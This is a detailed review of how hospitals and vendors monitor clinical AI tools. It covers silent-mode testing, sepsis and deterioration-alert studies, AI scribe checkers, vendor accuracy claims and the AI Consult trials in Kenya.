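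Vanderbilt's programme emphasises fairness. Its leaders call the work algorithmovigilance, a term modelled on pharmacovigilance, the tracking of a drug's harms after it goes on sale. *Monitor for value*, DiMe's guide to implementing AI in health care, describes how two of those leaders, Peter Embi and Susannah Rose, approach it. They argue that removing race from a model's inputs is not enough to correct its disparities, and that a retrained model is effectively a new clinical tool that needs testing again. The guide mentions real-time monitoring and rapid-response procedures at Vanderbilt but reports no results from them.

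### Silent mode and subgroup checks

In silent mode, a tool runs on live patient data but clinicians can't see its output. Participants in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* valued silent mode because it shows how often an alert will fire, and how accurately, before it interrupts anyone. Duke includes a silent phase in its oversight process, according to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*. Stanford ran twelve models silently for *DEPLOYR* (2023) and found that their live results differed from estimates from old data.

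PACS-AI, an open platform for running imaging AI in hospitals, requires a silent phase before clinicians see any model's results. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* that six hospitals have installed it, but only the heart institutes in Montreal and Ottawa use it prospectively in care. The platform finds new scans in the hospital's archive, runs the right models and records the model version, inputs, output and clinician's response. The group noticed that the same model could give different results with different versions of a common software library, so it now ships each model with ten test examinations. A new hospital must reproduce the original results on these before it starts.

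The log also records why a model produced no result. In Montreal, three models that read heart angiograms (X-ray videos of the coronary arteries) generated 607 jobs in June and July 2026, of which 92 failed. All 92 failed because the platform had retrieved a study with no diagnostic angiogram in it. Without that record, a doctor would see only a missing result and might mistake it for a normal one.

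Silent mode can't show how clinicians will react, so PACS-AI collects their ratings of results. Over 13 weeks in Montreal, 78% of 638 ratings were positive. In 41 of the 140 negative ratings, clinicians reported a missed finding that mattered clinically. The ratings covered 15% of the reports, and Kadoury and colleagues caution that clinicians look at flagged and disputed cases more often than the rest. The 78% therefore measures approval among the cases clinicians chose to rate, and the model's accuracy could be higher or lower.

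Each PACS-AI model carries a label with its accuracy and calibration by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and imaging protocol. This breakdown matters because a model that performs well on average can still perform poorly for some patients. One model, DeepRV, estimates how well the right side of the heart is pumping. Its AUC was 0.83 in 82 heart-attack patients whom the researchers followed prospectively, but its listed limitations include an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance, in heart attacks caused by the right coronary artery. Doctors would especially want a reliable answer for these patients because this artery usually supplies the right side of the heart.

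Such checks take a lot of work. Lu (2022) reports that one audit of reliability and fairness took 115 person-hours over 8 to 10 months. The most common barriers were poor demographic data and lack of access to data. At that rate, a hospital with 40 tools would need about 4,600 hours to audit each tool once, or more than two years of one person's full-time work. PACS-AI's automatic recalculation should reduce the labour, but it can't supply ethnicity data that was never recorded.

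### Who can switch a tool off

Duke has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reporting system. According to *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), each tool has a clinical owner and a model owner. When someone flags an event, an AI clinical reviewer and a monitor from the governance team join the usual safety review, and the owners make the fix. Serious events go to the leaders of AI governance. Dashboards track the number and severity of events for each tool and location, but the paper does not publish the counts. *AEGIS*, which presents a different governance system, describes Duke's approach as periodic human review with no specified method for detecting drift. The system's developers have an interest in the comparison, but a programme that relied on reports would miss a slow decline that no one at the bedside noticed.

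Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to decide before launch how they will pause a tool and what staff will do without it. The second part is easy to forget, but if nurses have stopped screening for sepsis by hand because the software does it, switching off a bad alert may leave patients with no screening. The paper's account of Duke identifies who investigates and fixes problems, but not who can disable a tool overnight.

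PACS-AI has a more definite rule for bias. If the gap between patient groups crosses a limit, the model goes through silent testing again, and the hospital returns to an earlier version if the problem remains. Kadoury and colleagues don't say whether clinicians still see the model's results during the retest.

Censinet argues that a tool's technical owner and its clinical safety lead should each be able to disable it without waiting for a committee. It would allow the tool back only after staff had fixed the cause of the problem, run the tool silently and obtained the clinical owner's approval. Censinet sells risk-management software and offers no evidence that hospitals work this way, but the arrangement makes sense. If a committee met monthly, a fault would go unaddressed for two weeks on average. That delay would usually do more harm than an unnecessary pause, provided staff have a fallback.

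### What monitoring has changed

Duke gives the most detailed account of faults it found and fixed. In April 2026, clinicians testing a Scout task for discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes misread written descriptions of drug doses and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, so only a reader who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. Duke instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose, first in that task and later for every Scout user. A month later, testing exposed a rare fault in which part of the software could fail after it began returning evidence, so Scout might answer without any support. Duke moved the evidence check to just before the final answer and added two automatic tests that run before each new release.

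PACS-AI's review of its own models kept several from reaching clinicians. The programs for heart ultrasound lacked files they needed to run properly, and one model's label named the wrong type of scan. At Stanford, monitoring led to the new workflow for artery disease and the recommendation to replace GPT-4o mini. According to OwnYourAI, a review of the hospice tool also led Stanford to expand its use.

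Most of these faults came to light in testing before wide release. GPT-4o mini is the clearest example of routine monitoring finding fault with a tool already in use, but the public account ends with a recommendation. It is unclear from their reports whether these centres have had few serious failures or have published few, and a hospital has obvious reasons not to advertise a tool that misled its doctors. These centres are also unusually well equipped, with their own data scientists and software. Owens and colleagues found that most institutions and research groups elsewhere monitored tools by ad hoc methods.

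### The Epic sepsis model

University of Michigan researchers exposed the best-known failure of a widely used hospital model by testing it against patient outcomes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers identified sepsis from clinical criteria and diagnosis codes, and compared those cases with the scores the model had given before sepsis began.

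The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold Michigan used, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but only 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Doctors had already recognised sepsis in many of the 843. An early warning was supposed to help patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, and the model flagged only 183 of them, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

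The problem took a long time to emerge, even though hundreds of hospitals used the model. Nurses could see only the false alarms, which they might expect from a cautious screening tool, and the missed cases came to light only when someone looked for them. Wong and colleagues, who later tested the second version, note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them locally. The first version's reliance on antibiotic orders may also have made it seem accurate to the doctors who placed those orders.

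Tuttle and colleagues report that other outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The same software could therefore have performed much better or worse at another hospital than it did at Michigan.

Epic released the second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the first version was a regression with fixed weights, while the second combines many decision trees, uses a newer consensus definition of sepsis and learns from each hospital's own data. Wong and colleagues studied the second version at four health systems, with 227,091 hospital stays in total. At all four, it could catch 60% of sepsis cases with a positive predictive value above 12%. At Michigan, the first version had a positive predictive value of 12% and caught only 33% of cases. The two studies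 used different hospitals and definitions of sepsis, but this looks like a real improvement. Most alerts were still false, and Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals silence repeat alerts and validate the model locally. Local testing matters even more for the second version, because a hospital that trains the model on its own patients has a copy that no outside study has tested.

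## Products that review AI outputs and clinical decisions in real time

Few hospitals have the data scientists that Stanford and Duke used to build their monitoring programmes, and a growing number of companies offer to do the work for them. Many describe their products as working in "real time". This can mean that a dashboard updates every minute, though it may still take months of patient data to show that a model has become less accurate. It can also mean real-time review, which is an automatic check of an AI output or a clinician's decision while someone can still change the decision.

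### What the products check

Products for imaging AI mostly monitor the model. Observability Lens, from Ferrum Health, matches each prediction to the patient's later outcome, charts sensitivity and specificity over time, and lets a hospital compare two models on its own patients. Ferrum Health began selling the suite that includes it through Amazon's cloud marketplace in April 2026, and reported then that the company processed more than 10,000 studies a day (Ferrum Health, 2026). Lattice, from the start-up Lattice Health, tracks a model's agreement with radiologists, its drift, and its results in different patient groups. In *Lattice Health*, the founder, Park, asks readers for introductions to hospital leaders, so the product is probably at an early stage.

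The company deepc sells a similar product, deepcOS Insights. *How to Monitor AI in Radiology*, which Balci wrote for deepc, describes the work of Geraldine Dean, whose team oversees 15 AI tools in seven countries. The team studied a button that radiologists click to agree or disagree with the AI. In a set of cases where the radiologists had always agreed with the AI, the clicks showed only 70% agreement, so a hospital that relied on the button would have reported a false override rate of 30%. In a study of 1,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs, a language model that compared the AI's output with the radiologist's report came closer to the verdict of four independent radiologists than the button did. On 100,000 cases with over 100 findings each, the language model took three days, while human reviewers were still working on day 64.

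Other products check generated text and agents. Qualified Health turns a hospital's written AI policy into software limits, such as which staff may use a tool, and adds risk alerts and a way to pass doubtful outputs to a person, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New startup Qualified Health aims to build infrastructure for generative AI*. Fierce Healthcare's *Qualified Health locks in $125M in fresh funding to scale enterprise AI* (2026) reports that it had 400,000 users by March 2026. Parachute, a much smaller company, tests AI tools before a hospital buys them, then sends an alert when accuracy, bias or uptime crosses a threshold. Its co-founder Aria Vikram, posting on the forum Hacker News as ariavikram (2025), said that Columbia University's medical centre used it on live models. NeuronFeed's *Parachute*, a directory entry, lists the company as active, with at most ten staff.

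TORTUS, which makes an AI scribe, also corrects the text. Khalil's *Hardening The Shell* describes software that compares each note with the consultation and removes or rewrites anything the consultation does not support.

AI Consult checks the clinician's own decisions. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built it with OpenAI. A language model reads the record as the clinician fills it in and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician can ignore a yellow signal but must open a red one before continuing, and can still reject the advice. Penda Health and OpenAI reported fewer errors in visits where clinicians had access to the tool.

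Hospitals can also get monitoring software from their health records vendor. Epic released a free, open-source validation suite in 2024. It automatically matches data fields, which is the slowest part of validation, but the first version did not cover generative AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems*. Epic (2025) says that the suite works on both Epic's and other companies' models and now includes a tool for assessing AI-written patient summaries. The need for such tools is growing quickly, as use of Epic's chart summaries nearly tripled in the months after November 2025, according to Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), a company white paper that argues for outside evaluation.

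### How a check works

Suppose an AI scribe drafts an order for amoxicillin, a form of penicillin, for a patient allergic to penicillin. A checker can catch the error only if its data feed includes both the draft order and the allergy. If the allergy is mentioned only in a scanned letter that the feed leaves out, the checker will not flag the order.

An event in the record then has to trigger the check. Epic points outside developers to CDS Hooks, an open standard under which the record software contacts a decision-support service at set moments, such as when a doctor opens a chart or signs an order. A check at signing covers the finished order but interrupts a doctor who has already decided. An earlier check is easier to act on but will raise more alarms about unfinished work.

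A fixed rule that compares the drug with the allergy list is enough to check the amoxicillin order, and staff can test the rule fully. Checking free text usually requires a language model. In Khalil's example, a patient takes paracetamol "when needed", but the AI writes "500mg twice daily". No simple rule would catch that error, because the drug is right and the dose is ordinary.

The checker also needs a way to rank the errors it finds. Bednarczyk (2026) worked with a panel of eight experts to adapt an engineering method to AI-written clinical summaries. The method rates each type of error by how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. In the usual form of the method, a team multiplies the three ratings. On scales of 1 to 10, a wrong appointment date might score 6 × 3 × 2 = 36, and a missing allergy 2 × 9 × 8 = 144. The missing allergy is rarer but scores four times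 as high because it is dangerous and a reader can't see that anything is missing.

The severity level should determine how the message reaches the clinician. CDS Hooks allows three levels (information, warning and critical) and leaves the display to the record software, so the same critical alert might fill the screen at one hospital and appear in a side panel at another. The log should therefore record what appeared on the screen and what the clinician did next, as well as the checker's result and version.

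Escalation is the last step and the easiest to leave vague. If a doctor dismisses an allergy warning and signs the order, the software could alert the pharmacist before anyone dispenses the drug. A dashboard alert about falling accuracy needs to go to someone with the authority to pause the tool. If an alert goes to a shared mailbox, nobody may see it for days.

### Watching, editing and blocking

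Most of these products only watch. Some can change or stop an output, and their failures then matter more.

| Product | What it does when it finds a problem | What happens if it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Observability Lens, Lattice, deepcOS Insights, Parachute, Epic's suite | Updates a dashboard or alerts staff | Care continues, but drift can go unnoticed |
| AI Consult | Warns the clinician, who must open a red warning | Clinicians may take the lack of a warning as approval |
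| TORTUS's Shell | Deletes or rewrites part of the note | The hospital must either release unchecked notes or hold them back |
| Software that blocks outputs | Withholds the output | The hospital faces the same choice |

Openlayer says that its software blocks unsafe outputs before they reach patients. Blocking can prevent dangerous errors, but its false alarms do more harm than those of a warning. Suppose 10 of 1,000 orders a day are dangerous, and a checker catches nine of them but also flags 2% of the safe ones. It will flag about 29 orders, about 20 of them safe. Warnings on those 20 would take doctors a few seconds each to dismiss, whereas blocks would delay treatment until someone lifted them, which could be serious for a patient who needs antibiotics for sepsis. Blocking therefore suits a few clear-cut errors, with a quick way for a clinician to override it.

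Lattice's read-only design lets care continue if the product stops, which Park presents as a safety feature. The hospital also needs to know that the product has stopped, so a real-time checker should show "not checked" when it fails, never a blank space or a green light. Automatic retries can make failures rarer. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests of Hyperscribe, an AI scribe, 6.6% of attempts to write a note hit at least one error, and retries brought the completion rate to 99.6%. Most of these errors concerned the format of the output, so a completed note can still be wrong.

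### Hyperscribe, a vendor's own programme

Canvas Medical, which makes electronic record software, has published an unusually full account of how it monitors Hyperscribe, a tool it developed to turn the conversation in a consultation into chart entries, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. The results show what a hospital could expect a vendor to measure, but not whether real-time review works, because Hyperscribe does not review clinicians' decisions.

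The software transcribes the audio, picks out what needs recording, fills in the details and converts them into one of a fixed set of chart actions. Because Canvas can log every step, its engineers can trace an error to its source. In one case, the tool recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The engineers traced this to vague instructions about who was speaking, rewrote them and switched to a transcription service that was better at telling speakers apart. Complaints of this kind then fell to two.

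To compare seven versions of the software, Canvas used rubrics that 20 clinicians wrote for 823 cases, 736 of them from real consultations. Each rubric lists what a good note should contain and how much each item matters. There were two rubrics for each case, 1,646 in all, and a language model used them to score about 57,000 notes. The median score rose from 84% to 95%.

Almost all of that gain came when Canvas moved to newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the median rose to 94.7%. Three earlier rounds of changes to the instructions and structure had left it between 83% and 84%, and later changes to cut costs barely affected it. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models contributed more than their own engineering. The programme was useful for showing this, but it also means that the quality of the notes depends heavily on models Canvas does not control. About a quarter of the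 notes from the newer versions still scored 81% or less.

The scores have other weaknesses. Clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics, and Canvas accepted each one only if the language model, in three separate runs, scored the note the clinician thought best above the one they thought worst. This filter probably favoured criteria that a language model can judge easily. The clinicians also found treatment plans hard to turn into criteria, so the scores may be least informative about the part of the note that most affects care.

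Canvas also collected 107 comments from clinicians using the tool between September and December 2025. The share reporting errors fell from 79% to 30%, and the share with praise rose from 14% to 45%. These percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. Shah and colleagues don't report how many consultations took place, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the comments. They also acknowledge that early adopters may not be typical users. One of the investigation categories they list is more worrying, "cross-patient data contamination (root cause unclear)". They don't report how often this happened or whether Canvas solved it.

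Canvas paid for the work, and its employees or contractors ran it. Even so, the account is more useful than a single accuracy figure because it includes the changes that failed. It also reports that building the test took 919 hours of clinicians' time and that running it on each new version cost about $3,600. A vendor that has already built such a test has little excuse for not repeating it after every model update.

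### Checking what vendors claim

Vendors tend to overstate what the law requires of hospitals. HTI-1 requires developers of health record software to disclose information, but Parachute's launch post lists it among rules that require auditable proof that models are safe and fair. The EU AI Act's duties to monitor AI in medical devices after launch start in August 2028, but Balci calls monitoring after launch a legal requirement under the Act, and Openlayer gives August 2026 as the deadline for health care.

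Other claims conflict with basic statistics. Ferrum Health says its product catches drift "the moment it appears", but a hospital needs about 150 confirmed cases to detect a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%, however fast the software is. The same listing cites 45 million lives protected and 750,000 patient records analysed, so the number of records is less than 2% of the number of lives.

TORTUS promises that no unsupported content will reach the final note. In its own test, which ran in the background from September to December 2025, the share of notes without such content rose from 34% to 86%. This is a large improvement, but about one note in seven still had errors. The reported figures are also inconsistent. Khalil describes the sample as more than 130,000 consultations in one place and more than 150,000 in another, all with at least one detected error, but a chart shows only 81,253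 errors before correction. In a comparison with rival scribes on 50 consultations, 86% of TORTUS's notes were clean, compared with 74% for the next best product. That is a difference of six notes, which could easily be chance.

### The Pieces settlement

The best-known dispute over a vendor's accuracy claim involves Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' conditions and drafts notes. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals were using its products, according to a press release from the Texas Attorney General (2024). The state's investigation found the figure "likely inaccurate" and possibly deceptive.

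Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* reports that the company agreed to explain in its advertising how it defines and calculates its accuracy figures, and that a breach would count as initial evidence that it had broken Texas consumer law. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces may instead have an outside auditor support its figures. The company must also give customers the information they need to watch for patterns of error. The terms run through 2029, with periodic checks by the state, according to Rangel's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (2024).

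The settlement doesn't establish the true error rate. Pieces said the case concerned only how it reported errors under its own severity scale. Alder, in The HIPAA Journal, quotes the company's point that the industry has no shared scale for hospital summaries. This is fair, but it also means a buyer could not have known what "severe" meant.

If reviewers check n outputs and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To support the claimed rate of less than 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors, which would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a review, but that total does not show how many were checked. Shah and colleagues cite a study of another system with a hallucination rate of 1.47%, in which nearly half of the invented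 content was clinically major, or roughly 700 major errors per 100,000 sentences. The two rates use different definitions and units, so a hospital has to ask how errors are defined and what unit they are counted in.

Hospitals continued to adopt Pieces' products after the dispute. MetroHealth in Cleveland, for example, adopted them across its whole system in 2025. Smarter Technologies bought Pieces that September and launched a product that links Pieces' notes to billing.

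Buyers may not be well placed to test claims themselves. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports significant gaps in validation and testing environments, based on a survey of more than two dozen health system leaders. A hospital can still ask a vendor to show:

- what counts as an error, and whether the rate is per sentence, per note or per patient
- who looked for errors, in how many outputs, and whether they also looked for omissions
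- results from a silent trial on the hospital's own patients, including the number of false alarms per shift
- what clinicians see when the checker is down
- which models the tool and the checker use, and test results from before and after each update
- a log that the hospital can keep and give to an outside reviewer

### Whether the checker is independent

A checker that shares a model with the tool it checks may also share its mistakes. Suppose an AI scribe makes 100 serious errors. If the checker fails independently of the scribe and catches 80% of them, 20 remain. But if 30 of the errors come from a misunderstanding both share, such as misreading an abbreviation, the checker misses all 30 and catches 80% of the other 70, leaving 44. The checker's report won't show the difference, because it counts every missed error as a correct note.

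*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google employees, recommends using a checker from a different model family than the AI it checks. The paper warns that language models tend to favour their own output and longer answers. Using a different model helps but doesn't guarantee independence. In Stanford's Ensemble Monitoring Model, all five submodels agreed with 23% of the checked product's errors, despite their different designs.

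TORTUS's design has a related problem, because the same software finds the errors, approves the corrections and counts the errors that remain. Khalil acknowledges that the software does not yet reliably detect contradictions or missing context. Its simplest mode deletes unsupported statements, so it could remove the sentence about paracetamol and leave a note that looks correct but omits a drug the patient takes.

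A company that owns both an AI tool and its monitor has a conflict of interest, even if the two use different models. Ferrum Health calls itself independent, but it offers more than 60 AI models through the platform that grades them. Part of its fee rises with the number of studies processed, so it could lose money if a hospital switched off a model because of a poor grade. Qualified Health builds agents on the platform that monitors them. Its investors include a fund run by Anthropic and Menlo Ventures, and it lists joint projects with Anthropic that use the Claude model at University of Texas institutions. Epic supplies the health record, many of the AI tools and the software for validating them, though hospitals can inspect the validation software's open-source code. Lattice Health sells no imaging models, but Park is seeking contacts at both model vendors and hospitals, and a vendor that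 paid for monitoring might expect some say in what Lattice reports.

None of this proves that any of these companies has hidden a fault, and a vendor that checks its own tool can use internal data that outsiders never see. The hospital's best protection is to have clinicians review a random sample of the notes that the checker passed. If they read 300 and find no serious errors, the serious error rate among passed notes is probably below 1%. Two clinicians should read each note, because Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues report that physicians' ratings of the same output commonly differ by 30–40% or more.

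## Studies of real-time review in patient care and of clinicians' ability to catch AI errors

Real-time review reduced clinicians' errors in one large programme at primary-care clinics in Kenya, but a later randomised trial there found no clear improvement in patients' health. In hospitals, researchers have mostly studied alerts about deteriorating patients. Several of these studies report fewer deaths, though most were not randomised trials. All of these tools depend on a clinician to decide whether the AI is right, and in experiments clinicians often accept advice that researchers deliberately made wrong.

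### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied Penda's AI Consult tool at 15 clinics in Nairobi from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Clinicians had to click a button to run an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically whenever a clinician finished a part of the record, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the prescription. It showed green for no concerns, yellow for moderate concerns and red for safety-critical problems. Only the red signals appeared as pop-ups that the clinician had to acknowledge.

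At each clinic, Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians access to the tool. It ran silently for the others, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. The comparison covers 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with access and 18,990 visits to 49 clinicians without access.

To count errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group each came from. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors.

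| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction once coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (could be chance) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (could be chance) | 13% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that, by the physicians' standard, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29% with the tool, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

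In the first month, clinicians left red warnings unresolved in 35–40% of visits, whether or not they could see the warnings. Penda then appointed experienced users at each clinic to coach their colleagues, and showed each clinician how often they left red warnings unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Clinicians who could see the warnings also began to make fewer mistakes before any warning appeared. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, with no similar fall in the other group.

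Coaching probably helped, but the study cannot show how much. During the first month, Penda also rewrote some of the tool's instructions and fixed a fault that had delayed its warnings. Clinicians also had more practice by March. No group used the improved software without coaching.

The physicians' ratings also have a weakness, because the physicians judged visits from the written record and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asked the same questions but wrote down more of the answers would have scored better, which may explain part of the large improvement in history-taking. Longer notes are less likely to explain the fall in wrong prescriptions. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only a little more often than chance about whether it contained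 an error, but random disagreement of this kind is more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one.

The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. A clinician who took green to mean there was no error would therefore have been wrong about a third of the time. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% for every colour, so the colours did not help identify errors.

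Patients did not clearly do better with the tool. When Penda telephoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to quality, because those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%, compared with 12.3%). Clinicians spent longer on visits with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

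Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the comparison group. The tool had produced several red warnings, which were not shown to the clinician. An infant with low blood oxygen died in the AI group in the first month, when red pop-ups did not appear reliably. The tool had recommended oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw the message. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice had caused harm, which is reassuring about common harms, but staff reports can easily miss rare ones.

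OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and writing. The raters did not know which group each visit came from, which limited bias, but both organisations had an interest in a good result. The study also took place in walk-in clinics, and a tool that helps a clinical officer treat a fever may be much less useful to a hospital specialist treating a patient with five illnesses.

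### The later randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports another test of AI Consult, at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for this trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda. The team randomised 103 clinical officers rather than individual patients, because clinicians would carry what they learned from the tool over to their next patients.

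The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate instead favoured the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, which may explain the reversal. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group. Because the result changed direction after adjustment, it is weak evidence of a benefit, even if the adjustment was sensible.

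The trial could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failures. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Since only about 20 patients per 1,000 had a treatment failure, 13 fewer would be a substantial benefit.

Clinicians' decisions did improve. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they approved of the treatment plan were 1.7 times as high for visits with the tool as for visits without it. The researchers found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition.

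The panel also examined 1,000 red warnings and clinicians' responses to them. It judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these responses unjustified, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice. With AI Consult, doing too little about good warnings was a greater problem than following bad ones.

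About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure anyway, which may be why better decisions did not produce better outcomes. Two weeks is also a short time in which to see a benefit. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinical officer who heard an unusual heart sound in an infant and credits AI Consult with prompting the referral that led to a diagnosis of heart disease. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. If the tool did make the difference, most of the benefit to that child would come long after day 14. The clinicians in the control group may also have been better than ordinary clinicians. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, at nearly the same clinics, so some of them had probably used the tool already and may have remembered what they learned from it.

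Deaths and hospital admissions would be more convincing measures, but they are so rare in primary care that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change.

### Alerts that call a rapid response team

Death is much more common among hospital patients, so smaller studies can detect an effect on death rates. Many hospitals have a rapid response team, critical-care staff who go to the bedside when a patient on an ordinary ward gets worse. Nurses and doctors usually call the team themselves. In the studies below, software either called the team directly or prompted ward staff to act.

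Mount Sinai's *Real-Time Machine Learning Alerts to Prevent Escalation of Care* (2024) summarises a trial in which Matthew Levin and colleagues tested such alerts on four wards in New York. On some wards the software sent each alert to the ward team or directly to the rapid response team, depending on the predicted risk. On the others it generated alerts but did not send them. The trial covered 2,740 patients between July 2019 and March 2020, when the pandemic ended it early.

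The researchers expected alerts to reduce escalations of care. The rate was instead slightly higher on the alert wards, at 12.3 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 11.3, and 43% higher after statistical adjustment. Mortality in hospital or within 30 days was lower, at 7% compared with 9.3%. The hospital's press release, carried by Medical Xpress as *AI can help doctors make better decisions and save lives* (2024), presents the extra escalations as part of the benefit. Early escalation may well save lives, but this explanation needs a new trial because the researchers had predicted fewer escalations. The effect on mortality also only just reached statistical significance.

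In this trial, the admitting ward determined each patient's group. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients, such as how ill they were, but a ward with better staffing or a more experienced head nurse might have had fewer deaths even without alerts. With only four wards, one unusual ward can change the result. Randomly assigning the wards would have helped little, because randomisation balances such differences only when there are many wards.

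In a much larger study at RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, Thomas Nahass and colleagues followed 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals that used the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that Epic's record software recalculates every 15 minutes. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, explains that a score above 60 sent a message to the rapid response team's mobile phones. The software withheld the message if the patient was already in intensive care, was receiving comfort care, or had set off a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

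Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the team assessed 37.5% of high-risk patients after the tool's launch, up from 25.3% before, and that mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death fell by 18%. The raw percentages amount to a 24% fall in the odds, so differences between the earlier and later patients account for some of the improvement. Unrecorded differences may account for more.

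A before-and-after study also cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes in the same period, such as new treatments or extra nurses. The mix of patients classed as high-risk can change too. Suppose 1,000 patients reach a score of 60 before the launch and 231 die. If staff then measure vital signs more often, the software may catch a brief bad reading in another 200 patients who are less ill, of whom 10 die. Mortality in the high-risk group falls from 23.1% to 20.1%, although the tool has saved nobody. Risk adjustment corrects for this only if the records show that the extra patients were healthier. The health system rolled the tool out rapidly to ten of its hospitals. If it had done so slowly and in random order, researchers could have compared hospitals with and without the tool in the same months.

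The researchers credit the results to staff training, greater awareness and the phone alerts together. Pennic goes further, writing that the study "proved" what the alerts could do. Separate evidence suggests that the score was not the main reason for the results. Edelson (2024) compared early warning scores and found the Epic index among the least accurate, with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.83 for the National Early Warning Score, which uses no AI. A hospital that buys the score without organizing how staff respond to it cannot count on the same results.

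Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied the same index without randomising patients. They compared patients whose scores fell just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. These two groups should be almost equally ill, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alert. Among 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, the alert programme was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, not necessarily to the sickest.

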